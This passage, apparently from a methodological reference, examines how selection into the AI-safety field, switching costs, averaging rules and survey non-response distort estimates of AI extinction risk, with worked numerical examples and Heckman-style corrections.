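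Researchers could also ask people for estimates several times before they enter. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests repeated assessments before treatment in trials for chronic pain, because a patient might enrol during a flare. A fellowship programme could ask for estimates when people first sign up for its newsletter, when they apply, and a year after it accepts or rejects them. If the estimates at application are much higher than both of the others, that would suggest people apply when their estimates are at a peak.

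### Why there might be no fall

Even if a study avoided all these problems and found that entrants' estimates hadn't fallen, selection could still have produced the entire gap between the field and the population. If the reliability is 1, all differences between people are lasting ones, and a field of the most worried 5% averages 54% both on the first day and ten years later. For example, some people may have a lasting tendency to trust arguments about future machines more than others do.

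A small fall is therefore ambiguous unless researchers also know the reliability. Rearranging the formula gives

selection shift = fall / (1 − R).

If the reliability is 0.7, a fall of 0.2 implies a shift of 0.67, which would be a minor skew. If the reliability is 0.95, the same fall implies a shift of 4, which would be larger than the gap of 1.85 between the two surveys.

Estimates would also not fall if entrants had allowed for regression to the mean in advance. An entrant who knows that 30% of the spread in estimates is temporary can immediately discount an initial impression of 54% to 31%. If the same 5% of people joined and all of them did this, the field's average would start at 31% and stay there. The Bayesian entrants discussed earlier make a similar discount, although their estimates would still fall if the target value happened to be 5%.

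### People who have answered more than once

Several studies have asked the same people about AI more than once. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recontacted all 352 respondents to a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers about three years later. Only 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second. The change wasn't statistically significant in such a small group, and the question was about timing rather than danger.

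The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeatedly questioning a fixed panel like this one may help separate genuine changes of mind from noise. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made nine months apart about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale up to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual forecasts moved more than these averages suggest, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by more than a point. When every group's estimates rise, a fall among recent entrants would show only in comparison with everyone else's. But the question covered both good and bad impacts, and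 the published comparison doesn't separate out people who had moved into safety work.

The closest evidence on risk itself comes from an eight-week project in 2023, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics discussed their disagreement and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In log-odds, that is a fall of 0.29 and a rise of 0.18, both in the direction regression predicts.

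However, regression probably isn't the main explanation. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. The organisers had also recruited people for views they already held, so much of any regression would have happened before the first recorded estimates. And the participants spent eight weeks arguing with the other side, so their later estimates weren't independent reassessments. The project's data, published as Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, include estimates that the same participants gave at different points in the study, but these aren't independent either because the participants were debating the question the whole time.

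None of these studies compares people who entered AI safety with similar people who didn't, starting from the time of entry, so the predictions remain untested. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could provide a baseline. In the survey wave reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Asking the same panellists again would supply the missing reliability figure by showing how stable such estimates are. It would probably reveal little about entrants, since few established experts are likely to change careers between waves.

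## When people leave, and what switching costs do

If entrants' estimates tend to fall after they join, the field's average may drift back towards the population's, depending on who leaves. In the simplest model, people join as soon as their estimate rises above a threshold and leave as soon as it falls below the same threshold.

In the earlier example of 100 entrants, about 61 drop below the threshold when everyone reassesses the risk afresh, and about as many outsiders rise above it. Once the first group leaves and the second joins, the field again consists of the most worried 5% of the population and again averages 54%. A yearly poll of the field would give the same average each time, even though most of the original members had changed their minds and left.

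AI safety doesn't seem to lose people quickly. According to the MATS fellowship's call for applications, *apply to mats summer 2026*, about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field, notes that MATS is prestigious and may place more of its fellows than other programmes do. A separate count covering several fellowships also came to roughly 80%, but the review treats that number with caution. High retention could mean that members' estimates of AI risk are stable, or that members stay after their estimates have fallen.

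### Why insiders stay and outsiders wait

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, modelled a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product follows a random walk. The firm can't recover what it pays to enter, and it may also have to pay to leave. Dixit showed that the price at which the firm should enter is higher than its running costs plus interest on the entry cost, and the price at which it should leave is lower than its running costs minus interest on the exit cost. An idle firm has reason to wait because it can still enter later, and an active firm has reason to stay because, if it left and the price recovered, it would have to pay to enter again.

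When the price is between the two triggers, firms neither enter nor leave the market. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect outlasts its cause. Dixit's numerical solutions showed a significant gap between the triggers even when the unrecoverable costs were small. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that real firms seem to behave this way and often absorb operating losses for long periods before they close.

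In a career decision, how worthwhile safety work seems plays the role of the price, and it rises with a person's estimate of the risk. Entry costs include retraining and the loss of seniority in an old profession. People who leave may find that their specialised skills are worth less elsewhere and that their reputation among safety researchers doesn't carry over. Coming back could also be hard, since many of the field's fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. It should be easier for experienced researchers, because the field is short of them.

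A small example, worked out for this reference, shows how such costs separate the two thresholds. Suppose each person's estimate is always 2%, 10% or 40%, and moves between these values with the following yearly probabilities:

- from 2% to 10%, 0.1
- from 10% to 2%, 0.2
- from 10% to 40%, 0.1
- from 40% to 10%, 0.2

Safety work is clearly worth doing for someone who puts the risk from AI at 40%, and clearly not for someone who puts it at 2%. For someone at 10%, it is worth b dollars a year more than their best alternative, where b counts everything they care about and may be negative. Joining costs K dollars, leaving is free, and the interest rate is zero.

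Let G be the advantage, for someone at 10%, of already being inside the field. It includes this year's b. By next year the person has moved to 40% with probability 0.1, and being inside then saves the joining cost K. With probability 0.2 they have moved to 2%, where members leave and being inside is worth nothing. Otherwise they are still at 10%, and the advantage is still G. So

G = b + 0.1K + 0.7G, which gives G = (b + 0.1K)/0.3.

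An outsider at 10% should join only if G exceeds K, which requires b above 0.2K. A member at 10% should leave only if G is negative, which requires b below −0.1K. If joining costs $60,000, outsiders need a gain of more than $12,000 a year to join, while members will tolerate a loss of up to $6,000 a year. Between those figures, people join at 40% and leave at 2%. If joining were free, both decisions would switch at b = 0.

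The member stays to avoid having to spend $60,000 again. Staying because of the $60,000 already spent would be the sunk cost fallacy.

*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends the theory to many kinds of uncertainty. It finds that the band tends to widen as unrecoverable costs grow, and that well-established firms are more likely to exit when shocks are more persistent. Similarly, a safety researcher whose estimate falls has more reason to wait if they attribute the fall to a passing mood than if they expect it to last. If the yearly chance of moving from 10% back to 40% were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the member above would tolerate a loss of only $1,200 a year.

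### How the band changes the field's average

In the long run, four-sevenths of the population in this example are at 2%, two-sevenths at 10% and one-seventh at 40%. At these shares, equal numbers move up and down each year between neighbouring values. The population's average is (4 × 2% + 2 × 10% + 1 × 40%)/7 = 9.7%.

If the field keeps only people at 40%, its average is 40%. If people instead join at 40% and leave at 2%, some people at 10% are also members. People reach 10% from 2% twice as often as from 40%, so one-third of those at 10% are members who came down from 40% and haven't left. For every three members at 40%, the field then has two at 10%, and its average is (3 × 40% + 2 × 10%)/5 = 28%.

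| Who belongs to the field | Share of population | Field's average | Members leaving each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people at 40% | 14% | 40% | 20% |
| People who join at 40% and leave at 2% | 24% | 28% | 8% |
| Everyone at 10% or above | 43% | 20% | 13% |

The selection shift falls from 2.50 log-odds in the first row to 1.79 in the second. The average is lower in the second row because two in five members now hold an estimate at which they wouldn't join today, not because anyone there reasons badly or misreports a belief.

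A survey could look for these people by asking members when they joined. In the first row, newcomers and veterans both average 40%, while in the second row, newcomers average 40% and people who have stayed for four years average 27%. It would be more direct to ask members whether they would enter the field if they were starting again today.

### When switching costs raise the average

The last row of the table shows that switching costs can also have the opposite effect and raise the field's average. Suppose safety work is slightly better than the alternative for people who put the risk at 10%. With no joining cost, they would all belong and the field would average 20%. A joining cost that keeps them out until their estimate reaches 40% raises the average to 28%. The whole increase comes from the higher threshold for entry. Retention lowers the average, which would be 40% if members left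 as soon as their estimate dropped to 10%.

Since the same costs usually raise the entry threshold and lower the exit threshold, the net effect depends on how far each one moves. For the illustrative population, suppose estimates change in many small steps and tend to return to the population's mean. A person within the band is then a member if they were at the entry threshold more recently than at the exit threshold. Working out that share at each point and integrating over the bell curve gives

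selection shift = σ / (average of 1/λ across the band),

where λ is the inverse Mills ratio and the average covers every possible cut-off from the exit threshold to the entry threshold. For example, if people join at 26% and leave at 5%, 1/λ runs from 0.570 at the top of the band to 1.253 at the bottom and averages 0.838. The shift is 1.5/0.838 = 1.79, and the field's average is 24%. The other rows, also calculated for this reference, use the same formula.

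| Entry threshold | Exit threshold | Share of population | Field's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26% | 10% | 42% |
| 26% | 5% | 25% | 24% |
| 71% | 26% | 2% | 61% |
| 71% | 5% | 5% | 35% |

In the last row, the thresholds are equally far from 26% in log-odds, and the average is lower than with a single threshold. Any symmetrical band has this effect in the model, because 1/λ rises faster below the starting point than it falls above it. Switching costs can raise the field's average only if they raise the entry threshold by more than they lower the exit threshold. The model assumes that no differences between people are permanent. If some were, fewer members would drift down and retention would lower the average less.

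Switching costs could also affect how members reason. Someone who would lose a lot by leaving has a motive to keep believing that the work is necessary. If every member at 10% in the three-state example convinced themselves that the right estimate was 20%, the field's average would rise from 28% to 32% because of motivated reasoning rather than selection.

The two mechanisms lead to opposite predictions about members who found it equally hard to join but would not find it equally hard to leave. If everyone reasons honestly, members who would find it harder to leave should have lower estimates of AI risk on average, because they stay when others with the same estimates would leave. If the difficulty of leaving biases them, their estimates could be higher.

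### Leaving because the work doesn't suit

Many people leave a field for reasons unrelated to its central claims. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is a first-person account of a four-year attempt to become an AI alignment researcher, and its full title includes advice to readers to stay. It would be a mistake to count this departure as a judgment that the problem is unimportant.

In 1979 the economist Boyan Jovanovic proposed a theory of job changes in which neither worker nor employer knows in advance how productive the worker will be in a particular job. They find out as the worker gains experience, and poor matches end. *Job Matching and the Wage Distribution* (Moscarini, 2003) simplifies this by making each match either good or bad. The worker and firm revise the probability that it is good as results come in, and revise it fastest when they are least sure. The theory explains why the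 risk of leaving commonly rises at first, while evidence accumulates, and then falls, because most of the bad matches have ended. In *The Analysis of Inter-Firm Worker Mobility*, Farber found that the monthly chance of a job ending peaked at three months and then declined.

Changes of belief produce a different pattern when switching costs are high. In the three-state example, nobody leaves in the first year, because an estimate takes at least two years to fall from 40% to 2%. The yearly chance of leaving then climbs towards 10% and stays there. A wave of departures soon after entry would therefore suggest poor matches between people and jobs, unless switching costs are so low that people who only just passed the entry threshold leave as soon as their estimates dip. AI safety may have a smaller early wave than other fields because fellowships let people test their fit before taking a job.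 The initial MATS programme lasts 12 weeks, about as long as it took to reach the peak in Farber's data.

If everyone who is bad at the work leaves, and ability is unrelated to belief, the departures don't change the field's average belief. But a worried person may persist with work that doesn't suit them. Suppose half of the people in the three-state example are a poor fit and leave as soon as their estimate falls to 10%, while the other half stay until it reaches 2%. Among those who remain, the poor fits average 40%, the good fits average 28%, and the whole field averages 32.5%. Poor fits would then be overrepresented among the field's most worried members.

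### Why the field's size depends on its history

With a band instead of a single threshold, membership in the field depends on people's past estimates as well as their current ones. Suppose an alarm moves everyone at 10% in the three-state example up to 40%, and they all join. A year later the alarm turns out to be baseless, and everyone it moved returns to 10%. The population's average is 9.7% again, but the newcomers stay in the field. The field now contains 43% of the population instead of 24%, and its average has dropped from 28% to 20%.

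False reassurance has the opposite effect. If everyone whose risk estimate was 10% temporarily dropped to 2%, the field's members among them would leave, and they wouldn't rejoin when their estimates returned to 10%. The field would shrink to 14% of the population, and its average estimate would be 40%. So the same present evidence is compatible with either a large field that is moderately worried on average or a small one that is very worried.

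This undermines the earlier method of inferring the population's beliefs from the field's size and average. In the basic model, growth in the field and a fall in its average suggested that funding had lowered the entry threshold. A false alarm followed by a retraction produces the same pattern. The effect fades in this example because estimates keep changing and about 30% of the surplus membership disappears each year. It would last longer if people rarely changed their minds.

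The long-run averages also assume a field of constant size, but AI safety is growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety has been rising by 21% a year. In a growing field, a larger share of members joined recently and have had less time for their estimates to fall. If the number of entrants in the three-state example grew by 21% a year, members at 10% would make up 28% of the field instead of 40%, and the field's average would be about 32%. If recruitment then levelled off, the average would fall back to 28% over several years without any new evidence about AI.

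## Averaging the estimates of a selected group

The entry and exit models mostly describe a field by the mean of its members' log-odds. Surveys more often report the median or the arithmetic mean of the percentages. These summaries can differ widely even for an unselected group, and selection moves them by different amounts.

Suppose five people put the risk at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 90%. In a calculation made for this reference:

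- The arithmetic mean is (1 + 5 + 10 + 30 + 90)/5 ≈ 27%.
- The median, the middle answer, is 10%.
- The log-odds are −4.60, −2.94, −2.20, −0.85 and +2.20, which average −1.68, or 16%.

Forecasters often call the last of these the geometric mean of odds, because multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives the same result.

Now suppose an entry threshold keeps out the two people with the lowest estimates.

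| Summary | All five people | Three entrants | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 43% | 0.72 |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 1.35 |
| Mean of log-odds | 16% | 43% | 1.39 |

The arithmetic mean changes least because high estimates already accounted for most of it. The person at 90% contributes 90 of the 136 percentage points in the total, while the two people who stay out contribute only 6. Since no estimate can be below zero, a field's arithmetic mean cannot exceed the population's mean divided by the share who enter. If half the population enters, the arithmetic mean can at most double.

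The arithmetic mean may be too high even before selection, as it is in the illustrative population (about 10%, against a target value of 5%), so a small shift doesn't make it more accurate. If 10% of that population enters the field, the field's arithmetic mean is 42% (by numerical integration), about the same as its log-odds mean and slightly above its median. No summary removes the shift, because each uses only the answers of people who joined.

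### How wide is the gap between the two surveys?

The Summit attendees' median of 25% is five times the machine learning authors' median of 5%, but the attendees' arithmetic mean of 34.1% is only about twice the authors' 16.2%. In log-odds, the gap is 1.85 between the medians and 0.98 between the means, while in percentage points the gaps are nearly equal, at 20 and 18.

The gap between the means is narrower in log-odds than the gap between the medians because the authors disagree more with one another than the attendees do. The authors' long tail of high answers puts their mean 1.30 log-odds above their median, while the attendees' mean is only 0.44 above theirs. Selection would also produce this pattern, since it narrows the spread of opinion inside a field, so the smaller gap between means is not a sign that selection is weak. A test of a selection model should compare its predicted median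 with the survey's median, or its predicted mean with the survey's mean. Mixing means and medians changes the result greatly, since the attendees' mean is nearly seven times the authors' median, but the attendees' median is only one and a half times the authors' mean.

The authors' median is also sensitive to small shifts in the answers. It was twice as high on the question about losing control of AI as on the general extinction question, but Grace and colleagues report that the share who answered at least 10% was only four percentage points higher (51% compared with 47%). If about 40 of the 1,321 people who answered the general question had said 10% instead of 5%, the gap between the medians would have been 1.10 log-odds instead of 1.85.

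A median can also stay the same when the answers change. In 2022 and 2023, the survey asked how likely extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, would be if machines came to outperform people at every task. The median answer was 5% in both years, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who answered at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Most of the people who became less worried, or who didn't answer the second time, had been far enough above the median that it didn't change.

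### The case for averaging log-odds

One argument for averaging log-odds is that it fits with Bayes' rule. Suppose evidence arrives that triples everybody's odds. If the five people update and someone then averages their log-odds, the result is 36%. Averaging first and then tripling the odds also gives 36%. With arithmetic means, updating first gives 39% and averaging first gives 53%. (These figures were calculated for this reference.)

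Averaging log-odds also preserves differences between very small probabilities. If an outsider says 10% and a well-informed insider says 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. If the insider instead says 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, but the log-odds average falls from 1.0% to 0.3%.

The method has a good record on questions with known answers. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and found that averaging log-odds beat both the median and the arithmetic mean. A forum user later found the same order on about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with an average squared error of 0.130 for log-odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. But giving recent forecasts more weight reduced the error of every method by more than 0.01, so the choice of weights mattered more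 than the choice of method. Neither test used a group selected for giving high forecasts.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead for taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Suppose one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and each is equally likely to be the one who is right. The probability is then 5.5%, while averaging log-odds gives 3.2%.

Defenders of the arithmetic mean can also answer the argument from Bayes' rule. New evidence is informative about the experts as well as the event, so the average should give more weight to those who thought the evidence likely. In the example of tripled odds, weighting each of the five experts by the probability they had given the evidence raises their updated mean from 39% to 53%, the same result as averaging first and then updating.

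Toby Ord gives an example in which the choice of averaging method changes the decision. One option is worth 10 for certain. The other is a gamble worth 500 if it succeeds, and two experts put its probability of success at 10% and 0.1%. With the arithmetic mean of their estimates, the gamble is worth about 25 and is the better option. With the log-odds average, it is worth only about 5, so the certain 10 is better.

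The better rule depends on why people disagree. If they hold rival theories and one theory is right, the arithmetic mean is appropriate. If each estimate is a noisy reading of the same target value, as in the basic model of entry, averaging the log-odds of the whole population cancels the noise, while the arithmetic mean is too high.

### When the averaging rule changes the conclusion

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, using survey answers whose arithmetic mean was almost 10%. The 42 respondents were recruited through online communities interested in AI risk. They gave a probability for each of six steps in an argument adapted from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which catastrophe happens only if all six steps occur.

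Bates picked one answer to each of the six steps at random, usually from several different respondents, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. A single low answer makes the whole product small, and the other answers can't make up for it because none can exceed 100%. Averaging the log-odds of the products gives the headline figure of 1.6%. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord devised the original method to study why nobody has found alien civilisations. They used it to show the full range of possibilities, and Bates likewise considers the range more important than the average.

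In reply to a comment, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, without mixing people:

| How the answers were combined | Arithmetic mean | Mean of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Changing the averaging rule makes a difference of six or seven times, far more than mixing the answers does.

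The most damaging objection is that a log-odds average doesn't fit Bates's description of the products as possible worlds, some with low risk and some with high risk. The overall risk across possible worlds is the arithmetic mean of their risks. One commenter pointed out that 7.6% of the products were above 35%, so those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7% to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%. The log-odds average is easier to defend if the products are noisy opinions about one world.

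Mixing answers also assumes that someone who is optimistic about one step is no more likely to be optimistic about the next. Another commenter imagined one person who gives 10% at all six steps and another who gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If their answers are mixed at random, the arithmetic mean is ((0.10 + 0.99)/2)⁶, or 2.6%. Bates replied that the correlations in the survey were modest, but conceded that they might have lowered the result.

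Commenters also objected that the six-step structure favours low answers because it leaves out other routes to catastrophe. The survey reached a selected group, so even a perfect averaging rule would not show what the wider population believes. Bates noticed that the 14 self-described experts were more worried than the others, and suggested that people who find AI very worrying are the ones who put in the time to become experts.

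### Zeros and trimming

Some people answer 0% or 100%, which log-odds can't represent. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, seven participants put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

Analysts usually replace a zero with a small number, and their choice of number can greatly change the average. Suppose the person at 1% in the five-person example had answered 0% instead. Replacing the zero with 0.1% gives a log-odds average of 11%, and replacing it with one in a million gives 3%. The three entrants still average 43%, so the apparent selection shift ranges from 1.86 to 3.24, depending on the number substituted for one answer from somebody outside the field. (These figures were calculated for this reference.) Bates replaced 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, so a respondent who said 99.9% counted as more certain than one who said 100%.

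The median avoids this problem, and so does trimming, or dropping the highest and lowest answers before averaging. The forecasting group Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest of seven forecasts of nuclear risk and averaged the log-odds of the other five. In the five-person example, dropping 1% and 90% leaves an arithmetic mean of 15% and a log-odds average of 12%, so the choice between the two averages matters much less. When Bates dropped the top and bottom tenth of answers to each step, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

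Trimming both ends works best when extreme errors are equally common in both directions. In a selected field, the entry threshold has already trimmed the low end. The three entrants' estimates are 10%, 30% and 90%, so dropping the highest and lowest leaves 30%, three times the median of all five people. A better correction is to drop as many people from the top as the threshold kept out at the bottom. That removes the entrants at 30% and 90% and leaves 10%, the median of all five. But this works only if more than half the population entered and everyone who stayed out had a lower estimate than those who entered. Only a small fraction of the people who could join AI safety do, so this method would drop everyone in the field.

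### Extremizing

Averages of forecasts are often too cautious because each person knows only part of what the group knows. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each sees a different piece of evidence that triples the odds. Both say 75%, so any average of their answers is also 75%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%.

Extremizing corrects for this by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which pushes the answer away from 50%. In this example, a factor of 2 gives exactly 90%. The factor should be smaller when people share most of their evidence. In Satopää's 2014 study, extremizing the log-odds average gave the best forecasts, with factors between about 1.2 and 3.9. On Metaculus, a factor of 2.5 made the log-odds average worse on one common measure of accuracy, while 1.5 improved it on a set of recent questions. Forecasters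 there had become less underconfident over time, so a factor chosen from old questions could easily be too large for new ones. In 2021, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden gave a theoretical argument for extremizing when each additional forecast adds less information than the last.

All of this assumes that the forecasters' answers did not determine who was in the group. Agreement is informative among unselected people with separate evidence, but members of a selected field agree partly because people with other views stayed out. The table, calculated for this report, applies a factor of 1.5 to the basic model of entry, with a target value of 5% throughout.

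| Share entering | Field's average | After extremizing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 42% | 39% |
| 5% | 54% | 56% |
| 1% | 74% | 83% |

Extremizing moves the second average slightly closer to 5% and the last two further away. The direction depends only on which side of 50% each average was on. Extremizing also makes the correct average in the first row wrong, because people in the basic model don't hedge their estimates. If an analyst extremizes two groups' averages by the same factor, the gap between them also grows by that factor.

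Some forecasters prefer to push the average away from a typical rate for similar events instead of from 50%. That makes sense for rare events, but it is worse than using 50% for a selected field. With a typical rate of 5%, a field averaging 54% moves to 85%, as it did under the minimal pivot and for the same reason.

Ord uses a card game to show that you can't work out the right correction from the estimates alone and also need to know how people arrived at them. Three players each receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and whoever has the king wins. The first two look at their own cards and both say that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, or they would have said 0%, so the third player is certain to win. Averaging the two estimates gives 50%, and extremizing doesn't change that.

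### Weighting people by their chance of entering

Inverse-probability weighting adjusts the average using each person's probability of entering the group. If only one in 25 people with a certain view enters the field, each one who does should count as 25 people.

Suppose 100 people hold each of the five estimates, and worried people are more likely to enter the expert community, though some of the others do too. The figures were calculated for this reference.

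| Estimate | Chance of entering | Entrants | Weight | People represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 5% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 20% | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 30% | 40% | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 90% | 80% | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |

The 154 entrants' unweighted estimates have an arithmetic mean of 56%, a median of 90% and a log-odds average of 58%. Weighting the estimates restores the population's values of 27%, 10% and 16%.

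The correction makes the result less precise, because the result then depends heavily on a few people. If the group had happened to include only two people at 1% instead of four, they would represent 50 people instead of 100. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 500²/4,375 ≈ 57. So the 154 weighted answers are about as informative as 57 answers from a random sample.

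Errors in the assumed chances of entering the field also bias the result. If an analyst assumes that 8% of people who put the risk at 1% enter, when only 4% do, the weighted log-odds average is 21% instead of 16%. If none of them enter, as under a strict threshold, the field has nobody with that view to weight. Reweighting therefore requires at least a few people in the field with each view that is common outside it.

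Researchers can estimate some of these chances from public records. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and didn't answer their survey, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Each respondent with that many citations would get a weight of 1/0.69, or about 1.45. But most of the traits checked had no significant association with people's forecasts, so weighting by those traits would probably change the average little.

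For AI safety, the trait that matters most is the risk estimate itself, and no public record lists the estimates of people who did not enter the field. Measuring how the chance of entering varies with belief would require surveying those people, and a good survey would make the weighting unnecessary.

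## Correcting surveys for who enters and who answers

A survey of a field can be skewed twice, because people choose whether to enter the field and members choose whether to answer. Even a survey that included people who stayed out of AI safety would miss many of them, because most people who receive a survey ignore it.

Suppose 5% of the illustrative population enters the field with a selection correlation of 0.5, so the field's average estimate is 20%. If 30% of members answer a survey, and willingness to answer correlates at 0.3 with their estimates, the respondents' average is about 28%. (These figures are this reference's own calculations.) A perfect correction for non-response would bring the average back to 20%, still far above the population average of 5%.

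Non-response can also distort the baseline, since 85% of the machine learning authors contacted for the 2023 survey didn't answer. If willingness to answer were correlated at 0.3 with their estimates, an average of 5% among respondents would imply an average of about 2.5% among everyone contacted. The gap between machine learning and safety researchers would then be wider than it appears in the survey data.

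### Heckman's two steps

The economist James Heckman published the standard correction in 1979. In an earlier draft, Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated selection as a missing variable. People who were unlikely to be in the sample, but are in it anyway, tend to be unusual in some way that nobody measured. An ordinary regression leaves this out, but an analyst who can estimate its size can put it back in. The method works as follows:

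1. Take everyone who could have been observed, including those who weren't, and fit a model that predicts each person's probability of being observed. Heckman uses a probit model, which assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve.
2. Convert each observed person's probability into an inverse Mills ratio, λ. It is close to zero for someone who was almost certain to answer and high for someone who was unlikely to.
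3. Regress the observed estimates on whatever traits affect them, with λ as an extra variable. The coefficient on λ estimates r × σ, the selection correlation times the spread of opinion. Setting λ to zero gives the average for the whole population.

Suppose researchers invite 20,000 people from the illustrative population and offer a randomly chosen half a larger payment. In this group 30% answer, compared with 15% of the others, and willingness to answer has a correlation of 0.3 with people's estimates. The steps, worked out for this reference, are:

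- λ is 1.159 for the better-paid group and 1.554 for the other.
- The better-paid respondents average −2.423 in log-odds, or 8.1%, and the others average −2.245, or 9.6%.
- The coefficient on λ is the difference in averages divided by the difference in λ, which is 0.178/0.395 = 0.45.
- With λ at zero, the average is −2.423 − 0.45 × 1.159 ≈ −2.94, or 5%.

The correction recovers the right answer but makes the estimate less precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.8% to 6.6%, and the sampling error is about seven times that of a simple average of all 4,500 answers.

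Selection can also turn out to have little effect on an estimate. Heckman applied the method to American women aged 30 to 44, whose wages were known only if they worked. Selection had an important effect on the estimates of how much women worked, but he found little evidence that it affected the estimates of hourly wages.

### Why the method needs an outside influence

The payment in the example changes who answers but is assumed to have no direct effect on what anyone believes about AI. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

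Without a variable like this, the method has little information for correcting the bias. If everyone has the same probability of answering, λ is the same for everyone. Heckman shows that a regression can still estimate how traits affect the outcome, but its estimate of the outcome's overall level is biased, and that level is the main thing people want to know from a survey of AI risk.

The probability might instead vary only with something that also affects belief, such as how much a person has read about AI. The analyst then has only the slight curvature of λ to separate the effect of reading from the effect of selection. As the share entering a field falls from 10% to 1%, λ rises from 1.755 to 2.665. Halfway between the two cut-offs, λ is 2.201, and a straight line would give 2.210. The correction would depend on that difference of 0.009, which is meaningful only if opinions follow a bell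 curve closely enough.

### Paying people to answer

Randomised payments seem ideal, and Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested them in *Selection in Surveys*. Norway's statistics agency surveyed people about work during the COVID-19 lockdown of spring 2020. It randomly offered them either nothing or a chance of between 1% and 10% of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Government records showed the employment and earnings of everyone invited, including those who didn't respond, so the right answers were known.

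The offer raised the response rate from 45.7% to 51.6% in the groups with the best odds, but it made the sample less representative. Before the lockdown, 57% of the population had a job. Among respondents, the figure was 63% without the offer and 68% with the best odds. A Heckman model extrapolated from this increase that people who still hadn't answered were even more likely to have jobs, and estimated employment at 83%. Weighting respondents by age, sex, schooling and immigration status didn't remove the bias either, and often increased it.

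Reminders had the opposite effect to payment. Among people who would answer early without being paid, 65% had jobs, compared with 55% of those who answered only after a late reminder. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some non-respondents see the invitation and decide it isn't worth their time, while others never see it. Money attracts busy people but can't attract anyone who missed the email, so the paid groups provide little information about people who never saw it.

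A model that allowed for both kinds of non-respondent did better. Assuming that 40% of people never saw an invitation, it produced ranges that contained the true value for five of the six outcomes studied. However, it assumes that people's answers don't change between reminders. Dutz and colleagues warn that this is less plausible for beliefs about current or future events, which would include AI risk. The 2023 survey of machine learning authors was open for only about two weeks, so this may be a minor problem there. *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) offers another correction based on follow-up, which doesn't require researchers to randomise payments or reminders.

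AI Impacts nearly ran the right experiment. In a pilot for the 2023 survey, it offered $50 to 5% of the researchers on its list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid group.

Comparing the risk estimates that the two groups gave before this change would be a fair test for non-response bias, but probably too weak to be useful. Each group had about 1,000 people. If 15% of the paid group and 10% of the unpaid group answered, a correlation of 0.3 would make their averages differ by only 0.09 log-odds, about half the sampling error of that difference. (This was also calculated for this reference.)

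The influence must also be strong enough to change who responds. In 2022 the team varied the logos and affiliations on its invitations, but this made no systematic difference to response rates, so the variation would be useless for a correction. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect.

### Finding something that changes who enters

Correcting for entry is harder because the first step needs data on people outside the sample. Heckman calls a sample censored if the data can be used to estimate each person's chance of being in it, and truncated if they can't. A survey with a list of everyone invited is censored, but a survey of AI safety researchers is truncated because nobody has a list of everyone who could have joined the field. A good outside estimate of the share who joined would help, as would a fellowship's list of applicants, although that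 list leaves out people who never applied.

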